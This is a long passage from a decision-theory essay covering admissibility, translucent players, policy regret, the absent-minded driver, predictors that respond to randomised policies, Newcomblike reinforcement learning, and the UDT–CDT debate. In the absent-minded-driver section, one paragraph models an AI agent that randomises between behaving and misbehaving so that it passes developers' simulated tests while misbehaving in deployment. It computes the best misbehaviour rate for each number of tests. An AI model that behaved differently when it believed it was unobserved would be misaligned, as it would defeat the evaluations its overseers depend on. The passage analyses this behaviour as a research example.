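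The main theorem extends this to players who reason about each other. *Common counterfactual belief of rationality* means that every player is rational, that each believes the others would still be rational if she switched strategy, that each believes the others would still believe this, and so on. Halpern and Pass prove that a strategy is compatible with this condition exactly when it survives repeated deletion of minimax-dominated strategies. As *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017) points out, the classical procedure eliminates any minimax-dominated strategy, so the new procedure is more permissive.

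Admissibility can still exclude a lot when it is applied repeatedly. In a game that Halpern and Pass describe, two players each name a whole number, say from 1 to 100. Both receive the lower number, and whoever named the higher one gets an extra 0.5. Naming 1 earns at most 1, and naming anything else earns at least 1.5, so the first round deletes 1. Once neither player will name 1, naming 2 earns at most 2 and any higher number earns at least 2.5, so the second round deletes 2. Repeating this leaves only 100 after 99 rounds.

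The theorem also departs from the classical case by considering dominance only by strategies that do not randomise. Demski's example has three acts with payoffs (2, 2), (1, 10) and (10, 1), and the two entries can be treated as the payoffs against another player's two strategies. An even mixture of the second and third acts guarantees an average of 5.5, compared with 2 for the first act. But the second and third acts each have a worst payoff of 1, so neither minimax dominates the first. A translucent player can justify the first act by believing that she would get only 1 if she switched to either of the others.

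### Restrictions that might help

One option is to assume that the others' strategies and beliefs would stay the same if a player switched strategies. Halpern and Pass show that exactly the classical strategies then survive, so cooperation is irrational again. This assumption is reasonable for players who cannot observe or predict each other, but it rules out the cases that make embedded agents different.

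They also suggest a milder restriction that limits how much a player's beliefs about the others may shift when she changes her own choice. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, let q be the probability that the other player cooperates if she cooperates, and q′ the probability that he cooperates if she defects. Cooperating is worth 3q and defecting is worth 1 + 4q′, so cooperating is rational only if q exceeds q′ by at least 1/3. If her choice can't shift the probability by that much, she should defect. For the two firms, a shift of 1% is enough to justify not suing. The bound on the shift must therefore come from knowledge of how transparent the players are. Halpern and Pass leave the general theory for future work.

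A third possibility is that the players know which strategies the others are using. Each player must then get at least what she could guarantee herself against the strategies that survive deletion. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting guarantees 1, so a player who knows that the other will defect will not cooperate, which would give her only 0. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are the only outcomes left.

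For agents that learn over many rounds, some researchers limit the environment's memory. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, consider a player who repeatedly chooses an action and sees only the resulting loss, which an adversary may base on all her actions so far. They measure her *policy regret*, which is her total loss minus the loss she would have had if she had repeated the best single action from the start and the adversary had reacted to that. The standard measure, external regret, keeps the adversary's reactions to her actual past actions fixed. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) proves that a sequence of actions can do well on one measure and badly on the other.

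Suppose the player chooses some action y first with probability p > 0, and the adversary assigns her a loss of 1 in every later round if she began with y. Her expected loss is then p in each later round, whereas repeating any other action from the start would have given her no loss. Her policy regret therefore grows in proportion to the number of rounds, but her external regret is zero because no later action would have reduced her loss. Arora and colleagues show that an adversary with unlimited memory can make any player's policy regret grow this way. If the adversary remembers only the last m actions, the player can repeat each action for a batch of more than m rounds, so that most of the losses she observes depend on that action alone. With a finite set of actions, her policy regret over T rounds then grows no faster than about T^(2/3), so her average policy regret per round goes to zero.

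A related assumption is that the agent can recover from its mistakes. In the simplest kind of trap, the agent's first action fixes its reward at either 1 forever or 0 forever, and the agent does not know which action is the good one. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* calls an environment *recoverable* if the future value available to the agent depends less and less on its past actions as time goes on. An agent using Thompson sampling repeatedly picks an environment at random according to its current beliefs and follows the best policy for that environment for a while. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016) proves that this agent's average regret goes to zero if the environment is recoverable and the discounting meets some conditions. But an embedded agent can hardly assume that every mistake is recoverable, since its surroundings could destroy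 it.

Even if these assumptions are true, dominance excludes no more policies than before. An environment with no memory of the agent's actions can produce the history after which π and a rival policy first differ, give a reward of 1 for π's next action and 0 for any other, and then give every policy the same rewards. This environment is also recoverable. The rival gets less reward than π in it and so does not dominate π. The same argument works for any π and any rival, so every policy is still admissible. Average regret is a more demanding standard because it ignores such one-off losses.

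Dominance can exclude more policies only if the agent removes environments from its list. The inspector could do this because she knew how accurate her test was. Removing an environment has the same effect on the choice of policy as giving it a probability of zero. An agent that considers the buddy environments very unlikely, but not impossible, has no reason to remove them, and admissibility gives it no way to account for their low probability.

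## Randomisation by copies and in front of predictors

The theorem for whole policies assumed that the agent tosses her coin before anything reacts to her, so that every copy and predictor responds to the one policy the coin selects. But agents may randomise later. For example, two copies of a program may each draw their own random number, or a predictor may know the odds the agent will use but not the result. Her expected utility may then differ from the average of her deterministic policies' expected utilities, and the set of payoff vectors may not be convex.

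### The absent-minded driver

In *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) describe a man in a bar who is planning his drive home. He needs to leave the highway at the second exit, which is worth 4. The first exit leads to a disastrous area and is worth 0. If he passes both, he must spend the night at a motel, which is worth 1. The exits look alike, and he knows that when he reaches one he will not remember whether he has already passed one.

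His policy has to be the same at both exits, so he has only two deterministic policies. Always exiting earns 0 and always continuing earns 1. Suppose he instead continues with probability p at each exit, randomising afresh each time. He leaves at the first exit with probability 1 − p, leaves at the second with probability p(1 − p), and reaches the motel with probability p². His expected utility is

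4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

A fair coin gives him 1.25. The best value of p is 2/3, which gives him 4/3.

If the driver tosses a coin once, at the bar, and follows the result at both exits, he gets 1 or 0, so he averages at most 1. Piccione and Rubinstein prove, crediting a 1957 paper by Isbell, that randomising anew at each decision can beat every deterministic policy only if the agent may face the same decision twice without being able to tell. In other problems, expected utility is linear in the probabilities the agent uses at any one decision, so she loses nothing by choosing the best action there with certainty. The driver's expected utility includes a p² term, because he reaches the motel only by continuing at both exits, each time with probability p.

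The calculation doesn't require a bad memory. Isbell thought of the decision-maker as an organisation whose members share the same interests and act on common instructions, so we could also station an identical copy of the agent at each exit. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, study a similar problem in which developers test an AI agent in simulation and the agent cannot tell a test from real use. If it misbehaves in a test, it gets 0. Once deployed, it gets 10 for misbehaving and 1 for behaving. With exactly one test, an agent that behaves with probability p expects 10p(1 − p) + p², which is the driver's formula with 10 in place of 4, and its best p is 5/9. With n tests it expects pⁿ(10 − 9p), and with nine or more tests its best policy is always to behave. (In the version that Tewolde and colleagues illustrate, the number of tests is random.)

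Such problems are also harder to solve. Tewolde and colleagues explain that expected utility is a polynomial in the agent's probabilities, with higher powers when the agent faces the same decision more than once, and that finding the best policy is NP-hard. A commercial solver finished on only 28% of their 61 test problems.

Piccione and Rubinstein were mainly interested in a different puzzle, which is that the driver may want to abandon his plan when he reaches an exit. A reply called *The Absent-Minded Driver* accepts that the considerations at the bar and on the road differ, but denies that they conflict. The dispute depends on what the driver should believe about his location. The plan made at the bar is enough to show that mixing need not be linear.

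### A policy that is optimal for no prior

The driver's problem does not contradict the complete class theorem. The problem has only one state, and the available payoffs form the convex interval from 0 to 4/3. The only admissible policy, p = 2/3, is also optimal. The theorem can fail only if there are at least two states.

The following artificial problem produces such a failure. Two copies of an agent each choose A or B. Each copy chooses A with probability p, independently of the other. In state 1 the agent gets 1 if both copies choose A, and in state 2 she gets 1 if both choose B. Otherwise she gets 0. The payoff vector is therefore (p², (1 − p)²).

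| Probability of A | State 1 | State 2 | Expected utility if each state has probability 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1/4 | 0.0625 | 0.5625 | 0.3125 |
| 1/2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 3/4 | 0.5625 | 0.0625 | 0.3125 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

Every p is admissible, because raising p always helps in state 1 and hurts in state 2. Now let π be the probability of state 1. The expected utility of p is

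πp² + (1 − π)(1 − p)²

If p is strictly between 0 and 1, then p² is less than p and (1 − p)² is less than 1 − p. The expected utility is therefore less than πp + (1 − π)(1 − p), which is a weighted average of π, the value of always choosing A, and 1 − π, the value of always choosing B. At least one of these two policies is therefore better than p. Every policy that randomises, including p = 1/2, is thus admissible but not Bayes-optimal for any prior.

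On a graph, the payoff vectors form a curve from (1, 0) to (0, 1) that bends towards the origin. No line separates this curve from the points that dominate (1/4, 1/4). The tangent at (1/4, 1/4) corresponds to a prior of 50%, but the rest of the curve lies above it, with the dominating points, so p = 1/2 is the worst policy under that prior instead of the best.

Someone might still choose p = 1/2, because it guarantees an expected 1/4 in either state, while each deterministic policy gets 0 in one of them. When an agent chose between (1, 10) and (10, 1) by the best worst case, the theorem supplied a prior that made her choice optimal, but no prior makes p = 1/2 optimal here. The argument that she is irrational also fails, because no available policy would give her more in one state without giving her less in the other. A Bayesian can object that she loses expected utility under every prior,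 but this assumes she should evaluate her policy by a prior.

### Sharing a coin

If both copies can see the same coin, they can choose A together with probability q and B together otherwise. The payoff vector is then (q, 1 − q). A fair coin gives (1/2, 1/2), which dominates (1/4, 1/4). Every policy of randomising independently is now dominated, because setting q = p² gives the same payoff in state 1 and 1 − p² in state 2, which is more than (1 − p)². The admissible policies are those whose payoff vectors lie on the line segment from (1, 0) to (0, 1), and all of them are optimal for a prior of 50%, as the theorem requires.

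A shared coin, by contrast, does not help the driver, because he needs to act differently at the two exits. The kind of randomness available depends on how the copies work. Two copies of a program that generate pseudorandom numbers from the same seed always get the same numbers, while copies that use noise in their own hardware do not.

Both situations appear in work on teams whose members must all follow one policy. *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which two identical self-driving taxis each choose between taking people home and taking people to work. If one taxi is enough for each group, the team gets 2 when the taxis split up and 1 when they don't. The best shared policy is then for each taxi to toss its own coin, for an average of 1.5. If each group needs both taxis, the team gets 1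 when they make the same choice and 0 otherwise, and tossing separate coins is the worst shared policy. It is still a Nash equilibrium, because neither taxi can improve the result by changing its policy alone. Sudhakara and Nayyar (2023), in *Optimal Symmetric Strategies in Multi-Agent Systems with Decentralized Information*, give a similar example in which two agents lose 1 if they act alike, and point out that a team free to give its members different strategies never needs to randomise.

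Engineers face the same gap between admissibility and optimality when they design one policy for several objectives. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) considers an agent with several candidate models of its environment and examines whether every Pareto-optimal policy maximises some weighted sum of its values in those models. The complete class theorem addresses the same question, with the models as states and the weights as a prior. *Multi-objective Model-based Policy Search for Data-efficient Learning with Sparse Rewards* (2018) explains that weighted sums can miss some of the best trade-offs if these do not form a convex set. According to *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024), weighted sums may miss some Pareto-optimal policies when the agent must act deterministically, but not when it can randomise. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) describes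 building the randomised policies as mixtures of deterministic ones.

Those results concern environments that do not react to the policy, where randomising between deterministic policies can achieve any weighted average of their expected losses. With the two copies, each deterministic policy is optimal for some prior, but independent randomising instead adds admissible policies that are not optimal for any prior.

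The shared coin suggests a general remedy, in which the agent tosses one coin early to select a value of p and her copies then use that value for their own independent draws. The available payoff vectors now include every average of points on the original curve, so they form a convex set, and every admissible policy is again Bayes-optimal for some prior. That prior may have to give some states zero probability, because the agent is mixing infinitely many policies and Blackwell and Girshick's theorem no longer applies. The remedy also requires a coin that all the copies can use and whose odds nothing else reacts to.

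### Predictors that respond to probabilities

A predictor can have the same effect as a copy. Suppose that in Newcomb's problem the predictor runs the agent's program once, with independent random numbers, and fills the opaque box if that run one-boxes. An agent that one-boxes with probability p then has an expected payoff of 1,000,000p + 1,000(1 − p), which is linear in p. But if the predictor runs the program three times and goes by the majority, it fills the box with probability 3p² − 2p³, and the expected payoff is no longer linear in p.

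Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, study environments that depend on the agent's policy through arbitrary functions. In one example, Dorothea cooperates with probability p and believes that her twin Theodora will cooperate with probability 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³. Theodora would cooperate with exactly this probability if she ran three independent simulations of Dorothea, then did what the majority did with probability 5/6 and the opposite with probability 1/6. Independent simulations can reproduce a dependence exactly only if it is a suitable polynomial. They can approximate any continuous dependence as closely as we like, but not a discontinuous one.

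A jump can also remove the best policy altogether. Suppose the predictor reads p directly from the agent's source code and fills the box if and only if p is greater than one half. The agent's expected utility is

1,000,000 + 1,000(1 − p) if p > 1/2, and 1,000(1 − p) otherwise.

Her expected utility is 1,000,400 at p = 0.6 and 1,000,490 at p = 0.51. It approaches 1,000,500 as p falls towards one half, but at one half the box is empty and it is only 500. Every policy with p above one half is worse than one with p slightly closer to one half, and every other policy is worse than always one-boxing. So every policy is dominated and none is optimal. Since no policy is admissible, the admissible policies do not form a complete class.

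An early coin does not help here, since any average of payoffs below 1,000,500 is also below 1,000,500. There is no optimum because the set of attainable payoffs is not closed, and a small change to the problem can fix this. For example, p = 1/2 is optimal if the predictor also fills the box at exactly one half, and 51% is optimal if the agent can choose only whole percentages.

The practical loss is small, since the agent can get within 1 of the limit by choosing p = 0.501. A real predictor might also have to estimate a program's probabilities from sample runs because it can't extract them exactly, which makes its response continuous. With three runs, a best policy exists, and it one-boxes with a probability of about 0.9998. With 101 runs, the best probability is about 0.70, and it approaches one half as the number of runs increases.

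A policy is admissible if it is optimal for a prior that gives every state a positive probability, and neither the curve nor the jump affects the proof. The proof compares only two policies, so the set of payoff vectors need not be convex or closed. An exercise from the University of Bristol sets the same proof without assuming that there are finitely many states. So if an ex ante optimal policy exists for such a prior, an agent who picks one will never pick a dominated policy, however her copies randomise.

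The proof that every dominated policy is dominated by an admissible one also works without convexity, as long as the set of payoff vectors is closed and bounded. But the Bayes-optimal policies may no longer form a complete class. With the two copies, neither always choosing A nor always choosing B dominates p = 1/2.

### Newcomblike decision processes

The standard model in reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process, in which the agent's reward and next situation depend, perhaps randomly, on its current situation and action. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) introduced *Newcomblike decision processes*, in which the reward and next situation can also depend directly on the agent's policy. The reward for an action is defined even if the policy never takes that action. An optimal policy has the highest expected discounted reward.

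Their motivating example is a self-driving car. Suppose its makers choose at random each day whether it drives carefully or aggressively, and other drivers don't know which. Careful driving may well do better in this trial. But once such cars are common and known to be careful, other drivers may cut them off, and careful driving then takes longer than it did in the trial.

The learners that Bell and colleagues study increasingly favour the action with the highest estimated value, which is why they can converge only to ratifiable policies. If a learner's policy converges, its estimates approach the actions' actual values under that policy. The learner will then eventually stop choosing any action that is worse than another, and it will adopt any better action if it keeps exploring. The table applies this reasoning to four of Bell and colleagues' examples, each with two actions, where p is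 the probability of the first.

| Problem | Expected reward | Optimal policy | Ratifiable policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem (first action: one-boxing) | 5 + 5p | p = 1, worth 10 | p = 0, worth 5 |
| Death in Damascus | 20p(1 − p) | p = 1/2, worth 5 | p = 1/2, worth 5 |
| Coordinating with a copy | 2p² + (1 − p)² | p = 1, worth 2 | p = 1, worth 2; p = 0, worth 1; p = 1/3, worth 2/3 |
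| Penalty for uneven mixing | p − 100(p − 1/2)² | p = 0.505, worth 0.5025 | p = 1, worth −24 |

In one version of Newcomb's problem, the agent's policy determines the probability that the predictor fills the opaque box. The box contains 10 if filled, and the other prize is 5, so under any given policy, taking both boxes earns 5 more than taking only the opaque one. In Death in Damascus, the agent must stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and gets 10 if Death goes to the other city. Death predicts the agent's policy and chooses each city with the same probability as the agent. Any deterministic policy therefore leads to certain death, while an even mixture gives a 50% chance of survival.

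In the last problem, both actions carry a penalty that grows as p moves away from one half, and the first action always earns 1 more than the second. The penalty depends only on the policy, so a learner that chooses by comparing the two actions sees only the difference of 1. It ends up always taking the first action and earns −24, although mixing almost evenly would earn about 0.5.

A learner that stops exploring satisfies the weaker condition that all the actions it still takes have equal value. Every deterministic policy meets this condition, so such a learner could keep one-boxing because it never finds out that two-boxing would earn 5 more.

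If rewards and transitions vary continuously with the policy, an optimal policy always exists, and so does a ratifiable one. If they change abruptly, as with the threshold predictor, there may be neither. Even when a ratifiable policy exists, the learner may not reach it. In Death in Damascus, a learner that is almost always greedy, taking the action with the highest estimated value, can never settle, because the only ratifiable policy is an even mixture. A "softmax" learner, whose probabilities rise smoothly with its estimates, often settles in such problems if it becomes greedy slowly enough. But Bell and colleagues construct a problem with three actions in which this kind of learner almost surely never settles, because its updates tend to push it away from the only ratifiable policy when it gets near.

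They expect most real environments to be only partly Newcomblike, so they regard ordinary learners as a reasonable starting point. They also mention learners that estimate the value of whole policies instead of single actions. In principle, such learners avoid the failure in Newcomb's problem, because they would compare the policy of one-boxing with the policy of two-boxing.

### Stable policies and optimal policies

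Later research has mostly taken its name from *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022), which calls a policy *performatively stable* if it is optimal in the environment it brings about, holding that environment fixed. In a problem with a single decision, this is the same as being ratifiable. So in Newcomb's problem two-boxing is stable, since it is the best response to an empty box, and one-boxing is unstable. Mandal and colleagues show that an agent that repeatedly reoptimises for its current environment converges to a stable policy if the environment doesn't react too sharply to changes in the policy and the objective includes a suitable regularising term.

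Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, aim for the optimal policy instead. Their algorithm tries slightly different policies and measures how the reward changes after the environment reacts to each, so the measurement includes the policy's effect on the environment, which is left out when finding a stable policy. They prove that the algorithm gets within any chosen margin of the optimum in polynomial time. The proof assumes that the environment responds smoothly, that the agent visits every situation often enough, and that a bonus for randomising is large compared with the environment's reactions. The threshold predictor does not meet the smoothness condition, and the optimum is for the objective that includes the bonus.

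Mandal (2026), in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, drops the smoothness assumption by letting the agent randomise over policies. A mixture is globally stable if no single policy would do better on average in the environments that the mixture's policies bring about. Local stability is weaker because it weights any improvement in a situation by how often the agent's current policies reach that situation, so gains in rarely reached situations count for little. Mandal's algorithm approaches local stability in any environment, even one that reacts discontinuously, with a shortfall that shrinks as 1/√T over T rounds. Mandal also gives an example in which every mixture falls short of global stability by at least a fixed amount.

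In this model, the agent draws a policy at the start of each episode, and the environment reacts to that policy but, as Mandal states explicitly, not to the mixture. The early coin relied on the same assumption. If the agent tosses a coin to decide between always staying in Damascus and always fleeing to Aleppo, she dies either way if Death sees the result, but survives half the time if Death knows only the odds. Once a predictor responds to the odds, however, her payoff may no longer be linear in them. To restore convexity, she would need a still earlier coin, with odds that nothing reacts to.

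## From the best policy to the decision after an observation

An agent who has chosen a policy in advance still has to act when an observation arrives. The inspector can forget her policy at that point, because updating on the test result leads her to the same action. When a predictor reacts to the whole policy, following the policy and updating on the observation can lead to different actions, and some philosophers think the two methods then answer different questions.

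### When planning and updating agree

In Wald's setting, where nothing reacts to the policy, the agent can find the best policy by optimising for one observation at a time. Written with updated probabilities, the expected utility of a deterministic policy f is

V(f) = Σₓ P(x) Σ_θ P(θ | x) u(θ, f(x))

where P(x) is the prior probability of observing x and P(θ | x) is the updated probability of state θ. Suppose half of the inspector's parts are sound. Half of all parts then pass the test, and a part that passes is sound with probability 80%, so shipping it is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6. Shipping a part that fails is worth −6. She ships the parts that pass and scraps the others, for an average of 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 0 = 3, the figure that comparing whole policies gave.

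This equivalence bears on an objection in William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). Someone used to think she preferred avocado sandwiches to hummus, but she has now tasted both and prefers hummus. MacAskill argues that a theory that ranks choices by expected utility under her original prior will tell her to eat avocado. Demski replied in the comments that the best policy under that prior is to eat whichever she turns out to prefer. If she originally thought there was a 70% chance that avocado would be her favourite, then under that prior, always choosing avocado has a 70% chance of getting her favourite, while following her taste is certain to get it. A policy judged by the prior can still respond to evidence.

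The equivalence holds only if P(x) and P(θ | x) are the same for every policy and the utility depends on the policy only through f(x), the action the policy assigns to the observation the agent actually makes.

### Transparent Newcomb in full

Suppose the predictor in transparent Newcomb predicts only what the agent would do on seeing the second box full, and is right 99% of the time. A policy consists of an act g for a full box and an act h for an empty one.

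| On a full box (g) | On an empty box (h) | Chance of a full box | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-box | Two-box | 99% | 990,010 |
| One-box | One-box | 99% | 990,000 |
| Two-box | Two-box | 1% | 11,000 |
| Two-box | One-box | 1% | 10,010 |

The expected utility is now

V(g, h) = P(full | g) u(full, g) + P(empty | g) u(empty, h)

The act h appears in only one place, so the agent can choose it by updating. If she sees an empty box, she should take both boxes and collect the 1,000. But g also appears in the probabilities of both observations. An agent who updates on seeing a full box compares only u(full, two-box) = 1,001,000 with u(full, one-box) = 1,000,000. She counts the 1,000 gained by two-boxing but ignores the fall in the chance of a full box from 99% to 1%. One-boxing on a full box is better ex ante if the predictor is right more than about 50.03% of the time.

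If the predictor examined the empty-box branch instead, the best policy would be to one-box on an empty box and two-box on a full one. *Coherent Care* (Demski, 2026) describes the full-box version, but its analysis sometimes recommends leaving the small box when the large one is empty, which helps only in the empty-box version. The version determines which observation an agent can safely update on, although Demski thinks that such variations make little difference to most theories.

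### Whether policies and acts pose separate questions

MacAskill rejects the ex ante calculation when the agent already knows what she faces. His principle of Guaranteed Payoffs requires an agent who is certain of the state and of every payoff to choose the act with the highest payoff. In his example, Bomb, an agent must take one of two open boxes. If she takes the left box, a bomb inside it will burn her to death. Taking the right box costs 100. A predictor who errs once in a trillion trillion cases has left a note saying that she predicted the agent would take the right box and therefore put the bomb in the left. Functional decision theory, a close relative of UDT, recommends taking the left box, and MacAskill finds this recommendation absurd.

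If the predictor examined what the agent would do on seeing the bomb, an agent whose policy is to take the left box will find a bomb there only once in 10²⁴ cases. Her expected loss is below the 100 she saves unless burning to death is at least 10²⁶ times as bad as losing 1. But a commenter pointed out that the example does not specify what the predictor's simulation saw. If it saw no bomb, the agent's act on seeing a bomb has no effect on whether one is there, just like h in transparent Newcomb, and the best policy takes the right box. So Bomb is a counterexample only on the first reading, where the best policy conflicts with the best act.

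MacAskill explains such conflicts by distinguishing a criterion of rightness from a decision procedure. In chess, checkmate determines who has won, but a player who wants to win follows rules such as not bringing the queen out too early. CDT can evaluate both acts and kinds of agent. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting may be the right act even though the right sort of person to be would cooperate, for instance because others can tell what sort of person she is. On this view, two-boxing is the right act when the transparent box is full, and it is also good to be someone who would one-box.

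Demski reports that the philosopher Daniel Herrmann holds a similar view. Demski also compares the view with a distinction made by Cole Wyeth, who works on the theory of AIXI. Wyeth's post *Action theory is not policy theory is not agent theory* separates three subjects, and a sequel, *What makes a theory of intelligence useful*, defines them. Action theory is about the best action, policy theory is about the best policy when the environment may read it, and agent theory is about the best way to build a physical agent, including its computational limits. Wyeth doesn't think anyone has invented a general solution to policy theory.

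This reconciliation is consistent, but an agent for whom the two answers differ may pay to make them agree. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2018) describes a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent can first pay 300,000 to sign a contract that will fine her 2,000 for two-boxing. A causal agent signs if the predictor has not yet made its prediction, one-boxes because of the fine, and ends with 700,000. An agent who would have one-boxed without the contract ends with 1,000,000. MacAskill could accept this and say that the second agent has the better disposition.

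### A problem as something to put a procedure into

Demski rejects the reconciliation and argues that it relies on too thin a notion of a decision problem. *Coherent Care* uses the term *decision-point* for what many philosophers call a decision problem, which consists of an agent's present beliefs and utilities and the actions open to her. A *decision procedure* is a function from decision-points to actions. A *decision problem* in Demski's sense is a process that takes a decision procedure and produces a world, possibly with some randomness. The process can call the procedure at several decision-points but has no access to its source code.

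Every decision problem in Demski's sense is extensional, meaning that the outcome depends on what the agent would choose and not on how it reaches that choice. MacAskill objects that the best decision theory to have depends on the world, and that nobody should want to follow functional decision theory in a world where people burn its followers at the stake. That example fits Demski's definition only if the persecutors pick their victims by what those people would choose.

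Transparent Newcomb is easy to write as such a process. It runs the decision procedure on a full box, fills or empties the box accordingly, runs the procedure again on the actual contents, and pays out. We can run it with CDT, EDT or UDT and compare the average results. Demski thinks some other standard examples cannot accommodate every procedure. In the Smoking Lesion, a genetic lesion causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke, while smoking is pleasant and harmless. Suppose 90% of people with the lesion smoke and 10% of people without it do. An agent following CDT smokes whether or not she has the lesion. If everyone follows CDT, everyone smokes and the statistics are false. If only other people behave as the statistics describe, she has no reason to apply them to herself.

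Demski considers it unfair to give a procedure false beliefs and then blame it for a bad choice. A problem is *calibrated* for a procedure if the beliefs the problem supplies match what happens when that procedure is in it. Demski makes this precise in two ways, both for problems in which the agent acts on her present information without remembering earlier decisions.

Under *observation-calibration*, each consultation has an associated observation x, and the beliefs supplied must equal the true probabilities conditional on x, given that this procedure is in the problem. If x never occurs, the beliefs are unconstrained. The predictor may therefore consult the procedure about a full box and then leave the box empty. If the predictor is perfect, an agent who two-boxes on a full box will never see one. If the predictor sometimes errs, she may see a full box, and it really is full whenever she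 does. Transparent Newcomb is calibrated in both cases.

*Subjective-state-calibration* requires an agent's beliefs to be accurate across the runs in which she has them, including runs where she has them only in the predictor's imagination. The simple version of transparent Newcomb violates this condition, because the predictor gives an imagined agent the belief that the box is full when it may not be. To satisfy the condition, the problem must be changed so that the predictor consults the procedure about a box that *appears* full, and the agent has accurate probabilities about whether it really is, which requires her to allow for the possibility that she is imaginary.

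The first condition favours UDT because it permits a predictor to ask about observations that never happen. If we also score procedures by their average utility over the whole problem, the procedure that follows the ex ante optimal policy has the highest score by definition. The second condition favours theories that update, because it gives the agent enough information to take the predictor's questions into account when she acts. Its drawbacks are that it requires a view on how to divide credence between real and imagined copies, and that a predictor who imagines the agent without acting on the result can change which beliefs count as calibrated. Demski prefers the first condition as more general, but allows that the two might be equally expressive.

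This argument depends heavily on the scoring rule. MacAskill could accept both definitions and reply that average scores measure how good a procedure is, which he never denied, but leave open which act is right. Demski also argues that an agent is a collection of decisions with a shared purpose, much as an animal's organs serve the same animal, so good advice should not set one of her decisions against another. One test of such advice is whether some other procedure would be better when evaluated at one decision-point and no worse at the rest.

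This test is also a form of dominance, and it is weaker than UDT. In counterfactual mugging, the agent who sees tails prefers to refuse and the agent who would see heads prefers to pay, so neither policy is better for both. Demski accepts that an agent may refuse if she cares only about the world she is really in. That concession draws on *Geometric UDT*. Demski describes the proposal as unfinished.

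### What the procedure has to know

UDT has a drawback that CDT and EDT avoid. A decision-point contains the agent's beliefs after the observation, and these do not always determine the ex ante optimal policy. Consider two versions of counterfactual mugging, one where the prior probability of heads was 50% and one where it was 0.5%. If the agent's beliefs concern only how the coin landed, then after tails they are the same in both versions, because she is certain of tails. But paying is ex ante optimal in the first version and refusing is ex ante optimal in the second, where the chance of heads is below 1/101, so no function of her present beliefs can give the best answer in both.

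*Coherent Care* concedes this point. UDT defines an optimal procedure for any observation-calibrated problem, but no single procedure is optimal for all of them, so the agent must supply her own prior. CDT and EDT need only the decision-point (which for CDT must include causal information), and Demski describes this as a higher standard. Supplying a prior adds little difficulty for an agent that already has one, such as AIXI. For others, it is unclear what the prior should contain, particularly which mathematical truths it should assume. If an agent comes to describe the world in new terms, her old prior may not cover them. Demski suggests that the prior could then be part of her current state and change with it.

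Calibration also has critics. The Tickle Defence holds that a self-aware agent already knows about any urge to smoke, so smoking gives her no further evidence about the lesion. Lewis accepted this for fully rational agents, but thought that decision theory should also advise partly rational agents who do not fully know their own minds. Demski replies that nobody designing an agent puts flaws in on purpose. Barnett observes that a designer may dismiss a problem that an AI would never face in practice, but someone developing a theory of ideal rationality may not. So whether we can set aside uncalibrated cases depends on whether decision theory is a branch of design, which is part of what Demski and MacAskill disagree about.

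Perfect self-knowledge also creates a technical problem for EDT. An agent with calibrated beliefs assigns probability zero to any act it will not choose, and EDT cannot compute an expected utility conditional on an act with probability zero. Demski prefers to fix this by assuming that the agent takes every act with at least some tiny probability. Demski also regards calibration as a stand-in for a theory of learning, because real agents can be badly mistaken and Bayesian updating does not guarantee that they will become calibrated.

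### Acting as if one might be the simulation

An agent who thinks she may be imaginary can sometimes reach the ex ante optimal policy through CDT. Suppose Newcomb's predictor simulates her once, and she cannot tell whether she is real or the simulation. She gives each possibility a credence of one half and cares about what the real agent receives. If she is the simulation, one-boxing causes the predictor to fill the opaque box, which adds 1,000,000. If she is real, one-boxing costs 1,000. Cooper and colleagues average the two cases and find that one-boxing has an expected advantage of 499,500, so even a causal theorist should one-box.

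The same reasoning works for a box that appears full. Suppose the agent would one-box when she sees a full box, and would take both boxes if the second box were visibly empty. If she is the simulation, switching to two-boxing would leave the real agent with 1,000 instead of 1,000,000. If she is real, switching would gain her 1,000. With equal credences, one-boxing is better by 499,000 in expectation.

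The agent's credences need more care when the predictor is less reliable. Cooper and colleagues describe a predictor that tosses a fair coin. On heads it fills the box at random, and on tails it simulates the agent and follows her choice, so it is right 75% of the time. There is one copy of her on heads and two on tails (the real agent and the simulation), just as Sleeping Beauty wakes once on heads and twice on tails. "Halfing" keeps her credence in tails at 1/2 and divides it equally between the two copies there, so her credence in being the simulation is 1/4. "Thirding" makes it 1/3, because on average one copy in three is the simulation.

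With the usual prizes, both methods lead to one-boxing. They can lead to different choices if the opaque box holds only 2,500 when full and the other holds 1,000.

| Method | Value of one-boxing minus value of two-boxing |
|---|---|
| Comparing policies in advance | 1,875 − 1,625 = 250 |
| CDT with thirding | 2,500/3 − 2,000/3 ≈ 167 |
| CDT with halfing | 2,500/4 − 3,000/4 = −125 |

Thirding reproduces the ex ante trade-off because it weights each place the agent might be by the expected number of copies of her there. Dividing the ex ante advantage of 250 by the expected number of copies, 1.5, gives 167. Piccione and Rubinstein proved that if all the dependence comes from exact copies, every ex ante optimal policy is compatible with CDT when the agent forms her beliefs by a generalised version of thirding.

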